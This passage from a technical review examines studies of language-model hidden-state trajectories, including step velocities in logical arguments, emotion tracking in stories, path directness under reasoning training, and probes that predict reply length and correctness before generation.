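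Two states with the same step vector and different topics have only the step part in common, so their cosine is 1/10, or 0.1. Two states with the same topic and different step vectors have a cosine of 9/10, or 0.9. Anyone comparing positions would conclude that topic matters and logic hardly does. But the topic vector stays the same throughout an argument, so it drops out of the velocity:

(topic + step(t+1)) − (topic + step(t)) = step(t+1) − step(t)

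| Two arguments with | Position cosine | Velocity cosine |
|---|---|---|
| same logic, different topics | 0.1 | 1 |
| same topic, different logic | 0.9 | 0 |

This example reproduces the reversal that Zhou and colleagues found, although every position already contained the step vector. A linear probe could identify the step from a single state without error, because the topic part is orthogonal to the direction the probe would use. Subtracting each path's average from its points would also reveal the similarity, without using velocities. The logic doesn't show up in one measure of position here because the larger topic part outweighs it.

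Zhou and colleagues compared similarities and did not train a probe, so their results don't show whether information about logic is absent from the positions or only outweighed there. The full sequence of positions contains at least as much information as the velocities, because anyone who has the positions in order can compute the velocities. But information about logic could be missing from any single position, as in the earlier example of a model whose leading answer changes halfway through a reply.

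The example gives a velocity cosine of 1, well above the measured 0.17, because it leaves out how content changes from step to step, for example from moisture to thunderclouds to heavy rain. Suppose each state also has a content vector of length 2.2, unrelated between topics and between steps. The velocity cosine for two arguments with the same logic then falls to 1/(1 + 2.2²), or 0.17. If this is right, most of the movement still reflects subject matter, and logic accounts for about a sixth of its squared length.

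One result is weak evidence against the "outweighed" reading. If positions contained step vectors, shuffling the steps should lower the same-logic position score, because matching steps would no longer line up, but the score rose from 0.26 to 0.30. The evidence is weak because the expected drop in the extended example is only about 0.07, and shuffling also changed the topic and language scores by 0.03 and 0.04. Something else must have caused those changes, and it could also hide a small drop in the same-logic score.

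Other studies have found shared structure in position. Sun and colleagues report that when models write solutions to mathematics problems, different steps occupy separable regions, and the separation is clearer in deeper layers. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines versions of the block-stacking puzzle BlocksWorld that give its parts different names. Hidden states for the different namings converged over the long replies of the reasoning model QwQ. They also converged, slightly more slowly, in QwQ's base model when it only read the same replies. So structure shared across wordings is not always limited to movement.

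Any constant shift cancels as it does in the example, whatever the shift represents. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) trained small changes to a model's attention weights that steer its replies towards a chosen concept. In their example plots, steering moves the path of a generated reply to a different place but preserves aspects of its velocity and curvature. Adding the same vector to every state would preserve both exactly. The effect of their intervention varies with context, so it preserves them only approximately. The plots also show only the first six points of each path, in a low-dimensional projection.

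### Logic, or the form of the sentences?

The versions of a skeleton have more in common than their logic. In the nine-step example, all 80 versions have rules in steps 1 to 3, short statements of fact in steps 4 and 5, and conclusions in steps 6 to 9. A similarity that survives a change of topic and language therefore might not come from the underlying logic, though Zhou and colleagues reason that it must.

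The wording also recurs. In the English weather version, step 6 consists of "from", a number, "and", another number, and just two words about the weather. The German version cites the same two step numbers. Each point on the path is an average over the tokens of a step, so these recurring tokens contribute to it directly. A path could turn at step 4, where the text moves from rules to facts, and again at step 6, where the conclusions begin, whether or not the model represented the argument's logic.

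Step length could have a similar effect. An average over a few tokens usually varies more than an average over many, and Menger curvature depends on the distances between points. If every version of a skeleton has its short factual steps in the same places, the curvature series may correlate for that reason alone. Gjølbye and colleagues correct for reply length when they relate path shape to difficulty, and a similar correction would be needed here for the number of tokens in each step.

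*Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* provides independent evidence that sentence form bends paths. The straightening it reports at sentence ends in stories is part of a regular pattern in which curvature from token to token rises just before the end of a sentence and recovers after the last word. The study measures individual tokens, not averages over steps, so it can't account for these scores directly, but it does show that paths bend in regular ways in text that has no argument to follow.

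The shuffled baseline rules out some alternative explanations, but not one based on sentence form. If every path slowed down as the text grew longer, all arguments would have similar velocities and curvature whatever their logic, and this similarity would survive shuffling, which it didn't. However, moving a step also moves its wording, so shuffling would also change a path that depended only on sentence form.

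We can check this with an imaginary model that records nothing but sentence type, with 0 for a rule, 1 for a fact and 3 for a conclusion. Any argument made of two rules, a fact and a conclusion gives the path 0, 0, 1, 3 and the velocities 0, +1, +2. Shuffle one version into fact, rule, conclusion, rule, and its velocities become −1, +3, −3. The similarity to the other versions is gone, although this model never represented any logic. (This assumes that each text gets its own random order, which the near-zero scores suggest.)

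A more informative control would apply the same shuffle to all 80 versions of a skeleton. The sentence types would still match across versions, but the argument would be out of order. Another would keep the order and replace the fact in step 5, so that the conclusion in step 6 no longer follows. If the similarity remained after both changes, sentence form would be enough to explain it. Researchers could also feed the model each step on its own, which would prevent it from connecting a conclusion to its premises. Zhou and colleagues describe paths over isolated steps as noisier than paths over a growing text, but they report no similarity scores for the isolated-step paths.

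Zhou and colleagues present their findings as a challenge to the "stochastic parrot" view that language models don't genuinely understand language. The strength of the curvature result across languages counts in their favour. "If" shares little with its Chinese or Japanese counterparts as a string of characters, so a model that treats them alike has abstracted away from the literal words. But recognising a conditional in four languages is much easier than keeping track of which conclusions follow from which premises, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

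If similar curvature were a sign of successful reasoning, models with more of it should reason better. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (2025) allows a rough comparison. It gave four fine-tuned models sets of facts and rules, asked whether a statement followed, and compared how stable the curvature of their paths was across problems needing 6 to 11 inference steps (the paper calls this "depth", but it is unrelated to layers). BERT, in which each position can also use later ones, had the most stable curvature, followed by Flan-T5, BART and the decoder-only Qwen3.

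On problems in ordinary words, the models' AUROC scores have the same order: 0.76, 0.66, 0.62 and 0.50. When random strings replace the words, the order no longer matches, because BERT and Qwen3 tie at 0.60 while Flan-T5 scores 0.51 and BART scores 0.53. Four models are too few to establish a connection, and these also differ in architecture and training. The problems come from templates with fixed markers for "and" and "implies", so sentence form could explain the results here too.

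Zhou and colleagues also make the theoretical claim that the points of a path are samples from an underlying smooth curve. They concede that no experiment could rigorously verify this, since text comes in discrete units. Their proof constructs one such curve by fading tokens in gradually. But a smooth curve can be drawn through any finite series of distinct points, including those of a shuffled argument, so smoothness doesn't help explain why the paths in one set are more alike than those in another.

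It is also unclear how far the method extends beyond arguments written for the purpose. Damirchi and colleagues, who study displacement across layers on ordinary benchmarks, raise this objection. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) adds that the text must already be divided into steps. That paper also measures how much of an answer's wording a regression can recover from the features its error detector uses. A similar regression on velocities could estimate how much they reflect the wording of each step.

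### The emotional course of a story

Emotion in fiction is a second case of change over a text, with a different relation between movement and position. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read short synthetic stories and tracked happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust from sentence to sentence. In one story, a boy falls into a hole, finds a group of frightened creatures trapped in a cave and frees them. The model's happiness rating drops when the boy falls, its sadness rating rises when he finds the creatures, and both reverse by the end.

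*Meandering on Manifolds*, the interpretability company Goodfire's own account of the study, contrasts this "geometry over time" with earlier work on static representations within a single forward pass. "Time" here means progress through the text, so these are again reading trajectories.

To get the ratings, the researchers stopped the story after each sentence and asked the model how strongly each emotion applied so far, on a scale from 0 to 10. They used the probabilities of all eleven possible answers:

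rating = (1/10) · Σ i · p(i), summed over i from 0 to 10

So a model that gives 6 and 8 a probability of one half each gets a rating of 0.7. In a separate run, the researchers gave the model each story without questions and saved the hidden state at the last token of each sentence. They trained linear probes on 2,500 stories to predict the ratings from these states and tested them on 500 others. At layer 9, chosen because probes did about best there, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.09.

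So each emotion rating can be decoded from a single position, without velocity. The path shows how the ratings change. Two stories can both end with a happiness of 0.8, one after a disaster and the other after a pleasant afternoon, and the earlier states distinguish them. The final state might also distinguish them, since attention can retrieve the disaster and the question asks about the whole story. Bigelow and colleagues don't test whether the history of a rating can be decoded from the final state alone.

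The error of 0.09 is hard to judge without knowing how much the ratings vary. If their standard deviation is 0.3, the probes explain 91% of the variance, but if it is 0.12, they explain only 44%. The states also encode how far the story has progressed. If stories tend to end happily, a probe could predict some of the rise in happiness from the sentence number. A baseline that uses only the sentence number would show how large this effect is.

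Bigelow and colleagues included a comparison set of six loosely related concepts, such as animals and magic, which they expected to have no clear geometry. Probes predicted the ratings for these concepts almost as well as those for emotions, with an error of 0.11. The two sets differed more when the researchers made two maps of the concepts, one from the ratings and one from the hidden states, and compared the distances between concepts. The correlation was 0.92 for emotions and 0.71 for the comparison set. Both figures rest on little data, because six concepts have only 15 distances between them.

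The researchers also describe the paths through these maps as relatively smooth. Some smoothness is expected, because the story up to sentence eight contains everything up to sentence seven, so a rating of the whole text so far will usually change gradually. Running the same analysis on stories with shuffled sentences would show how much smoothness the overlap alone produces.

Unlike the work on logic, the study intervenes on the hidden states. Adding a vector for sadness raised the model's ratings of sadness and anger and lowered its rating of happiness. A vector taken from the probe had no lasting effect when added at one layer, because later layers cancelled it, but it did when added across seven layers. A vector computed as the difference between average states for contrasting texts worked at a single layer. These interventions change the positions of the states, and the model's answers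 change as a result. Zhou and colleagues report no comparable intervention on velocity, so their experiment does not show that a model uses the velocities they measured.

The emotion results come from one small model, which the researchers ran at reduced numerical precision. They chose the concepts by hand and applied each to the story as a whole, so the ratings can't distinguish a frightened character from a frightening story. They leave it to future work to study how such paths behave when a model itself writes long texts.

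## Does reasoning training change the path without changing what the prompt reveals?

In competitive programming, reasoning training seems to change the generation trajectory without changing what the prompt reveals about difficulty. Gjølbye and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models. After they corrected for reply length, harder programming problems were associated with more direct trajectories in the reasoning models but not in the others. Probes on the prompt-final state predicted difficulty about equally well in both kinds of model. The two kinds differed much less in mathematics and logic puzzles, and the programming result depends partly on the length correction used.

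### Six pairs of models on one scale of difficulty

Each pair consists of a reasoning model and an instruction-tuned baseline of the same family and size. Four of the reasoning models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and Phi-4-Reasoning learned by imitating OpenAI's o3-mini. QwQ-32B also went through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. QwQ-32B and the largest R1 imitator share a baseline, so the six comparisons use five baselines. The study compares finished models and doesn't follow any one model through its training.

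The models attempted 500 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, 500 mathematics problems and 500 Boolean satisfiability puzzles, which ask whether any assignment of "true" and "false" meets a list of constraints. To put difficulty on a continuous scale, Gjølbye and colleagues collected repeated attempts from 32 models and fitted a Rasch model in each domain:

P(model j solves problem i) = 1 / (1 + exp(b(i) − θ(j)))

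Here θ is a model's ability and b is a problem's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model should succeed half the time. QwQ-32B has a programming ability of 0.82 and its baseline has an ability of −1.89, so on a problem of difficulty 0 their expected success rates are 69% and 13%.

This ranking measures difficulty for language models, and it agrees only moderately with outside labels. Its Spearman correlation (the correlation between two rankings) is 0.55 with Codeforces ratings, 0.42 with the official levels of the mathematics problems, and 0.56 with the number of constraints in a puzzle. The ranking hardly depends on any single model, since leaving any one out gave a ranking that correlated above 0.99 with the full one.

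### Why longer replies look less direct

A walker who takes N steps of length 1, each in a random direction, typically ends up about √N from the start. This is because the squared distance from the start is N plus a sum of dot products between different steps, and those products average zero. Directness, the distance from the start divided by the distance travelled, is therefore about 1/√N, which is 0.10 for 100 steps and 0.01 for 10,000. The longer path looks ten times less direct even though the walker chose every step the same way.

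Biologists face the problem when they track animals, which tend to keep moving forwards. *Random walk models in biology* (Codling et al., 2008) describes walks in which each step tends to point the same way as the last. The influence of the initial direction still fades, so these paths also become less direct as they get longer.

Directness may fall even faster with reply length for hidden states. If they were independent points around a fixed centre, the first and last would be no further apart in a long reply than in a short one, and directness would fall as 1/N. The cosines Anderson measured between successive velocities are closer to this case than to a random walk, where they would average 0.

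Since harder problems lead to longer replies, raw directness falls with difficulty even if difficulty has no other effect on the path. In programming, the reasoning models' median correlation between raw directness and difficulty was −0.73. To remove the part due to length, Gjølbye and colleagues averaged directness over the five replies to each problem and fitted a line for each model and layer:

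D(i) = β₀ + β₁ · log N(i) + ε(i)

N(i) is the average number of tokens in the solutions to problem i, and ε(i) is the remainder, the part of directness that the line does not predict. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the remainder and difficulty.

For example, the line might predict a directness of 0.040 for an easy problem with short solutions and 0.020 for a hard one with long solutions. If the measured values are 0.038 and 0.024, the hard problem still has the less direct path. But its remainder is +0.004 and the easy problem's is −0.002, so the hard problem's path is more direct than its length predicts.

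### What remains after the correction

The medians over models, after correction, were:

| Correlation with difficulty | Reasoning models | Baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Directness, programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Directness, mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Directness, satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |
| Curvature variability, programming | −0.52 | −0.02 |
| Curvature variability, satisfiability | −0.07 | −0.07 |

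In programming, all six reasoning models had positive corrected scores for directness, and the difference between the reasoning models and the baselines appeared at all five layers. In mathematics, the reasoning models' median is barely above zero and the baselines' is below it, so the paper's description of a sign reversal in all three domains overstates the mathematics result. In satisfiability, the baselines show the association too, so it has little to do with reasoning training.

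Curvature variability is the standard deviation of the Menger curvature values along a path. The score of −0.52 means that in reasoning models, paths on harder programming problems bend more evenly than expected for their length, though they don't necessarily bend less.

A higher directness score also doesn't show that the middle of a path is straighter. For a fixed number of steps, directness can rise because the endpoints are further apart or because the steps are shorter. For example, a path of 1,000 steps whose endpoints are 20 units apart has a directness of 0.0020 if the average step is 10 units, and 0.0025 if it is 8. Separate results for endpoint distance and step length would show which varies with difficulty.

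The programming signal appears early. When Gjølbye and colleagues kept only the first 10% of each solution, every reasoning model scored within 0.05 of its score for the whole solution, so the result is unlikely to come from something peculiar to the last token. In mathematics, the scores of two R1 imitators grew from near zero over the solution, while Phi-4-Reasoning's score started negative and became positive about two thirds of the way through.

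The first 10% of a 10,000-token solution is 1,000 tokens, so an early signal may not be present at the prompt. An observer also could not compute this score while the model was writing, because finding the 10% mark requires knowing the solution's final length.

### Difficulty is decodable from the prompt in both kinds of model

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on prompt states from 60 models, using every layer and the last few token positions before the reply. For problems with difficulty labels based on human performance, the best probes' predictions had a Spearman correlation with difficulty of 0.88 on the AMC mathematics contests and 0.81 on Codeforces. The best correlation was 0.58 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with labels based on language models' performance.

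A linear probe in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) also sorted olympiad-style mathematics problems by difficulty from the last prompt token. It placed the easier GSM8K problems lower on the scale. The olympiad dataset came out after the Qwen2.5 models tested, so memorisation is a less likely explanation.

The results from Lugoloobi and Russell include four of the six pairs that Gjølbye and colleagues later used. Their best probe correlations were:

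| Reasoning model | Codeforces | Baseline | AMC | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.629 | 0.842 | 0.847 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.705 | 0.616 | 0.851 | 0.849 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.846 | 0.850 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.718 | 0.757 | 0.871 | 0.864 |

The reasoning model does better in two pairs and worse in two, on both sets of problems. Gjølbye and colleagues found the same with their own difficulty scale. In programming, the difference between a reasoning model's prompt probe and its baseline's stayed near zero and changed sign from pair to pair. Simple prompt features, such as length and the number of numerals, explained only about 4% of the variance in difficulty in programming and 8% in mathematics.

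So the prompt probes do detect difficulty, but they miss a difference between models in how strongly the shape of the path varies with difficulty. How well the probes detect difficulty and how strongly the path varies with it can change independently, just as a thermometer may work equally well in two houses when only one has heating that responds to the temperature.

The prompt-final state may still contain information about the path to come. The smallest R1 imitator wrote 30 solutions to each programming problem, and about 80% of the variance in its uncorrected directness was between problems. Random sampling could explain only the other 20% or so, which was between solutions to the same problem. A probe might therefore predict much of a path's directness from the prompt. Testing this would require training a probe on corrected directness, but Gjølbye and colleagues trained theirs on difficulty.

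They also trained probes on single states from within the solutions. In programming and satisfiability, these probes predicted difficulty less well in reasoning models than in baselines. In satisfiability, they explained 16% to 33% of the variance for reasoning models and 36% to 50% for baselines. But before training the probes, they removed the part of both the states and the difficulty values that length could predict. If length follows difficulty more closely in reasoning models, this step removes more of the difficulty information the probes are meant to detect.

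Some evidence suggests that training can change what the prompt reveals. Lugoloobi and Russell followed Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy on a standard test from 64.7% to as much as 76.2%. Probes for human-rated difficulty stayed stable or improved, but probes for difficulty as measured by language models got worse in the early and middle layers, in places by half. This before-and-after comparison addresses the question more directly than a comparison of sibling models, but it covers only one small model and one training run.

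### How much depends on the length correction?

A correction can itself create an association. Suppose five problems of increasing difficulty produce pure random walks, so that directness is exactly 1/√N and difficulty affects the path only through length. The relationship between 1/√N and log N is curved, and a straight line through it leaves a pattern in the remainders:

| Difficulty rank | Tokens | Directness | Remainder |
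|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.0316 | +0.0010 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 0.0158 | −0.0022 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 0.0112 | −0.0005 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.0100 | +0.0004 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 0.0091 | +0.0012 |

The Spearman correlation between difficulty and directness is −1 before the correction and +0.4 after it, and the sign changes entirely because the wrong curve was fitted before.

Gjølbye and colleagues have two answers to this worry. First, directness had little correlation with length left in their programming data, whereas the remainder in the example has a correlation of 0.4 with length. Second, they repeated the analysis using N^(−1/2), which is exactly right for a random walk, in place of log N, and the results agreed closely (a Spearman correlation of 0.96).

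Two other corrections did not agree with the main one. The first regresses log directness on log N, which would be right for any power law, including 1/√N and 1/N. The second compares problems whose solutions have similar lengths, so it needs no curve. For directness, their agreement with the main correction was −0.003 and −0.62, respectively. The paper still reports that reasoning models stay ahead of baselines in programming under all four corrections, though the size of the gap varies.

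Whether these statements are consistent depends on which models the agreement figures cover. If the figures cover all eleven models in programming, any two corrections that both rank every reasoning model above every baseline must have an agreement of at least 0.5, even if they reverse the order within each group. A figure of −0.62 would then mean that at least one correction does not fully separate the groups. If the figures cover only the reasoning models, the gap could remain under both corrections while the order of those models changes.

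Gjølbye and colleagues consider curvature variability the more stable measure, and its agreement with the main correction is higher, at 0.95 and 0.50. But the reasoning models' median in programming shrinks across the four corrections, from −0.50 to −0.46, −0.25 and −0.02. The last figure, from comparing solutions of similar length, is no larger than the baselines' median under the main correction. Curvature variability was also still moderately correlated with length after the main correction.

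Length also affects measures of dimensionality. Gjølbye and colleagues counted how many directions are needed to capture 90% of the variance among a trajectory's states. In programming, the reasoning models' median correlation between this number and difficulty fell from +0.65 to +0.18 after correcting for length. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) used a similar measure on generation trajectories from three Qwen2.5 models and separated easy from hard mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. Such high scores from dimensionality alone could largely reflect reply length, because a longer trajectory has more points and can therefore spread across more directions.

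### Answer boundaries and the gap in ability

Changing where a baseline's output is cut moved its score by up to 0.221. A shift of that size could account for the whole 0.16 gap in mathematics, but not the 0.45 gap in programming.

The cut also changes what kind of text the comparison covers. In programming, it typically came 97% of the way through QwQ-32B's output, but only 38% of the way through its baseline's, where the method cuts at the first block of code. The baseline's path therefore covers a short plan, while the reasoning model's covers nearly everything it wrote. The programming gap remained when Gjølbye and colleagues used the baselines' full output instead.

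A model's ability may affect its path as much as how it was trained. On the Rasch scale for programming, the reasoning models are 2.3 to 3.9 units more able than their baselines. In mathematics, the four reasoning models from the Qwen family rank slightly below their baselines. So the clearest difference in paths appears in the domain with the largest difference in ability. Many of the programming problems may be too hard for a baseline to solve, in which case differences in difficulty among them would have little effect on what it writes.

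Looking at correct and incorrect solutions separately helps a little to distinguish the effect of training from that of ability. Among correct programming solutions, the median score for directness is +0.40 for reasoning models and −0.11 for baselines, so success alone doesn't produce the association. Among incorrect solutions, the gap is much smaller, with medians of +0.10 and 0.00. Each baseline solved only 52 to 183 of the problems at least once, mostly easier ones, and this narrow range of difficulty makes an association harder to find. Comparing only problems that both members of a pair solve about equally often would distinguish the two effects more clearly.

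In satisfiability, the same split shows a larger difference between the two kinds of model. The medians are +0.51 and +0.23 for correct solutions, and +0.31 and +0.16 for incorrect ones. Pooling correct and incorrect solutions may therefore hide a difference between the two kinds of model, which nearly tie over all solutions.

### Changes of strategy in the text

To see whether the shape of a path is reflected in the text, Gjølbye and colleagues had three small language models label every sentence of the programming solutions for behaviours such as changing strategy, expressing doubt and verifying a result. They then used a statistical decomposition to estimate how much of the association between difficulty and corrected directness each behaviour could account for.

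For the smallest R1 imitator, changes of strategy accounted for 82% of the association and expressions of doubt for 98%. These figures can't be added because the two overlap. For the other three R1 imitators, the figures were between 71% and 145%. (A share can exceed 100% when the rest of the association has the opposite sign.) For QwQ-32B, they were only 28% and 12%. For Phi-4-Reasoning, verification was the strongest correlate, at 85%, and doubt contributed nothing.

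The four models with the strongest pattern all learned from the same teacher and may share its writing habits. "Direct" describes the distance between hidden states, not how efficiently the model reasons, so it isn't contradictory that solutions with more changes of strategy have more direct paths. Since the sentences and the hidden states come from the same solutions, the analysis can't show whether the behaviour shapes the path or merely accompanies it.

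### Removing or adding the difficulty direction

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states along which predicted difficulty rises. Working mainly with the smallest R1 imitator, Gjølbye and colleagues tested whether this direction produces the link between difficulty and path shape.

They first deleted the direction from recorded states and measured the paths again. In programming, the score at the middle layer was +0.4829 both before and after. They then deleted further directions until probes could hardly predict difficulty, and the score moved to +0.4828. This shows that the path measure doesn't depend on those few directions. But the model's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and removing a few barely changes the distances between them. Editing recorded states also can't show what the model would have written without those directions.

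A more direct test changed the states during generation. At every step of the chain of thought, the researchers added a multiple of the difficulty direction, from −3 to +3 standard deviations, and for comparison did the same with a random direction and one at right angles to the first. None of the three produced a steady change in the score, and solution length stayed within 5%. (The reported average lengths of 38,000 to 41,000 tokens are hard to square with the study's stated limit of 32,768.)

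At strength zero, no vector is added, so the three conditions are identical, but their scores are +0.53, +0.37 and +0.32. This difference is noise, and it is larger than the variation in the difficulty direction's scores across all strengths, which range from +0.36 to +0.53. The experiment could therefore have detected a large effect of steering but not a moderate one.

Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that reasoning training may independently cause models to encode difficulty and to adapt their path. But their probes decode difficulty just as well in models without reasoning training, which counts against the idea that the training causes the encoding.

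Steering along a difficulty direction did coincide with changes in behaviour in a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. When Lugoloobi and Russell pushed it towards "easy", its replies were shorter, it used more code and it was more accurate on mathematics problems. The unsteered model often repeated itself until it reached the length limit, so the gain may come largely from breaking those loops. Adding random directions of the same size would show whether the effect is specific to the difficulty direction.

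## What can be read before the reply begins?

Probes on the model's hidden state at the last token of the prompt can predict roughly how long the reply will be, which answer it will give and whether that answer will be right. These predictions don't clearly show that the model has planned its reply, because the wording of the prompt often predicts the same things. Some studies compare their probes only with chance or prompt length, which are weak baselines.

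### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied how far ahead text can be predicted from a single hidden state. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", a model writes "New" and then "York". The hidden state at "in" has to produce "New", but it might also contain information about "York".

They tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, at 1,000 positions in its own training data. The targets were the tokens the model would write next under greedy decoding, so each state was in effect the prompt-final state for a short reply. One method fitted a linear map from the state to the model's later predictions. Another transplanted the state into a run of the model on unrelated text and checked whether the original continuation appeared there. The unrelated text was either an ordinary phrase or a "learned prompt", a sequence of vectors trained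 to bring the continuation out. The accuracies at the best layer were:

| Tokens beyond the next one | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Transplant, ordinary phrase | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Transplant, learned prompt | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

The transplant does about as well three tokens ahead as one, probably because Pal and colleagues added the intervening tokens to the text at each step. By the time the model has to produce "City", "New York" is already in its input. The linear map gets only the state, so its accuracy, which falls by almost half, is the better guide to how quickly the information fades. The transplanted state does contribute something, since the learned prompt was more than twice as accurate as a baseline that predicts each token from the one before it. All of these figures may be somewhat high for ordinary text, because the test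 used only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly.

Accuracy for the later tokens peaked in the middle layers. This fits the earlier suggestion that the last layers specialise in the next token.

### Length, steps and answers

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, extended the question to whole replies. They trained probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer, to predict six attributes: the number of tokens in a reply, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, which of four animals appears in a story, which option the model picks in a multiple-choice question, whether that option is correct, and whether the model judges a factual statement correctly. The main experiments used greedy decoding on four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on their base versions, so sampling didn't limit what the prompt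 probes could predict.

An early token can reveal an attribute of the reply. If a model is about to answer in French, a probe that detects the language can predict "oui" over "yes" even if the model has no plan for the answer. Dong and colleagues therefore told the models to explain first and answer afterwards, and discarded replies that began with the answer.

The instruction-tuned models' probes predicted reply length with a Spearman correlation of 0.80 to 0.85, against 0.41 to 0.64 for the base models. For the number of steps in school arithmetic problems, the correlations were 0.67 to 0.82 for the instruction-tuned models and 0.63 to 0.84 for the base models. The instruction-tuned models' probes did worse on a second dataset of the same kind, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.64 for length and 0.47 to 0.66 for steps. Probes for the other four attributes beat chance on both the original and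 the second datasets.

Probes decoded length and number of steps best in the middle layers, and the animal and the chosen option best in later ones. They decoded correctness about equally well at every layer after the first few.

However, some of the states came from partway through a reply. To get more examples, Dong and colleagues cut replies short at random points before the key information and included the states at the cuts. For the number of steps, the label at a cut was the number of steps still to come, and the label for length presumably worked the same way. Mixing these states with prompt-final ones can raise the correlation considerably. If half the examples came from near the end of a reply, where few tokens remain, and half from the prompt, a probe could reach a Spearman correlation of 0.87 by predicting one low value for all the late states and one high value for all the prompt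 states, without distinguishing long replies from short ones. How much this affects the reported scores depends on how many cuts the data contain and where they fall.

Dong and colleagues also applied their probes for the animal and for correctness at successive points in the replies. Accuracy started high, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that models first plan the reply as a whole, then focus on local wording, and finally have enough context to make the outcome clear. But if most cuts came shortly before the key information, the probes had few training examples from the middle of replies, which alone may explain the drop.

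Chance is also a weak baseline for these attributes. "Write an essay on the French Revolution" calls for a longer reply than "What is the capital of France?", and a classifier trained only on the prompts' text could learn this. Dong and colleagues showed that the probes predict reply length much better than the models' own estimates do. So the hidden states contain information missing from those estimates, but the prompt's wording may contain it too.

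### Whether the answer will be right

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used stronger baselines in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. They trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a problem, using the model's states at the few template tokens between the end of the question and the start of the reply. One baseline used only the number of words in the prompt. The other, TF-IDF, used which words it contained and gave rare words more weight.

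Their largest model, GPT-OSS-20B, has low, medium and high reasoning settings. The model answered each mathematics problem five times, and its most common answer counted as its solution. The AUROC scores, averaged over three problem sets, were:

| Reasoning setting | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 86.6% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
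| Words in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Prompt length | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

The linear probe's advantage varied widely among the smaller models. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with greedy decoding, the probe scored 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a prediction based on the words. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe scored 0.68, below the 0.73 from prompt length alone.

Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning makes the success signal in the prompt harder for a linear probe to extract, and that the probe with a hidden layer partly recovers it. Both conclusions rest on few failures. One of the three problem sets, the 2025 AIME competition, has only 30 problems, and the model solved 93.3% of them at the high setting, leaving two failures. Moving one of these failures from the bottom of a probe's ranking to the top would change the AUROC for that set by 0.5. If the three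 sets have equal weight, the average would change by 0.17, more than the drop from 0.78 to 0.64.

A larger test, on 2,975 problems from the AMC contests, doesn't have this weakness. The probes predicted what share of five replies to each problem would be correct. The linear probe's Spearman correlation with the actual share fell from 0.58 at the low reasoning setting to 0.40 at the high one. The word baseline's correlation also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25. The words of a problem don't change with the reasoning setting, so the success rate itself must have become harder to predict.

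Part of the reason may be that a strong model's success rates are hard to tell apart. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, there is a 77% chance that all five of its replies will be correct, and the problem then looks the same as one it always solves. Success may also depend more on what happens during the reply when the reasoning is longer. The two declines were nearly equal, so there is no evidence that the hidden states lost information that the words still had. Correlations for the probes of human-rated difficulty, covered in the previous section, stayed between 0.83 and 0.84 at all three settings.

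A probe can be useful even if these questions remain unanswered. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the predictions to send each problem to one of five options (two smaller models and the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B), weighing expected success against cost. On the MATH benchmark, this routing matched the accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost.

### Whether the code will pass its tests

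In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026), a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt predicted which programming tasks a model would solve, and prompt length accounted for only a small part of the signal. The model, a Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, solved 40.1% of 444 tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark at the first attempt. The probe had an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone, and more flexible models of length did no better. After Di Cicco removed the part of each hidden-state coordinate that a linear function of length could predict, the probe still scored 0.842.

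So the probe detects more than length, but it might still be detecting the kind of task. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran their baselines on the same benchmark. For two Qwen2.5-Coder models, a baseline using only the words of the task scored 0.86 and 0.84, compared with 0.91 and 0.90 for linear probes and 0.64 and 0.61 for length. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the word baseline scored 0.83 and the probe 0.81. These scores aren't directly comparable with Di Cicco's 0.842, because the models and the measure of success differ (Lugoloobi and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of five attempts passed). Still, a baseline that uses only words might well come close to 0.842.

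The probe may also be partly predicting reply length, because Di Cicco's model could write at most 1,024 tokens per attempt. A task that needs a longer reply fails even if the model could otherwise have solved it. The reported margin of ±0.008 covers only the variation between random splits of the same tasks. With 444 tasks, a standard formula gives a margin about four times as wide.

### Finding a trait without eliciting it

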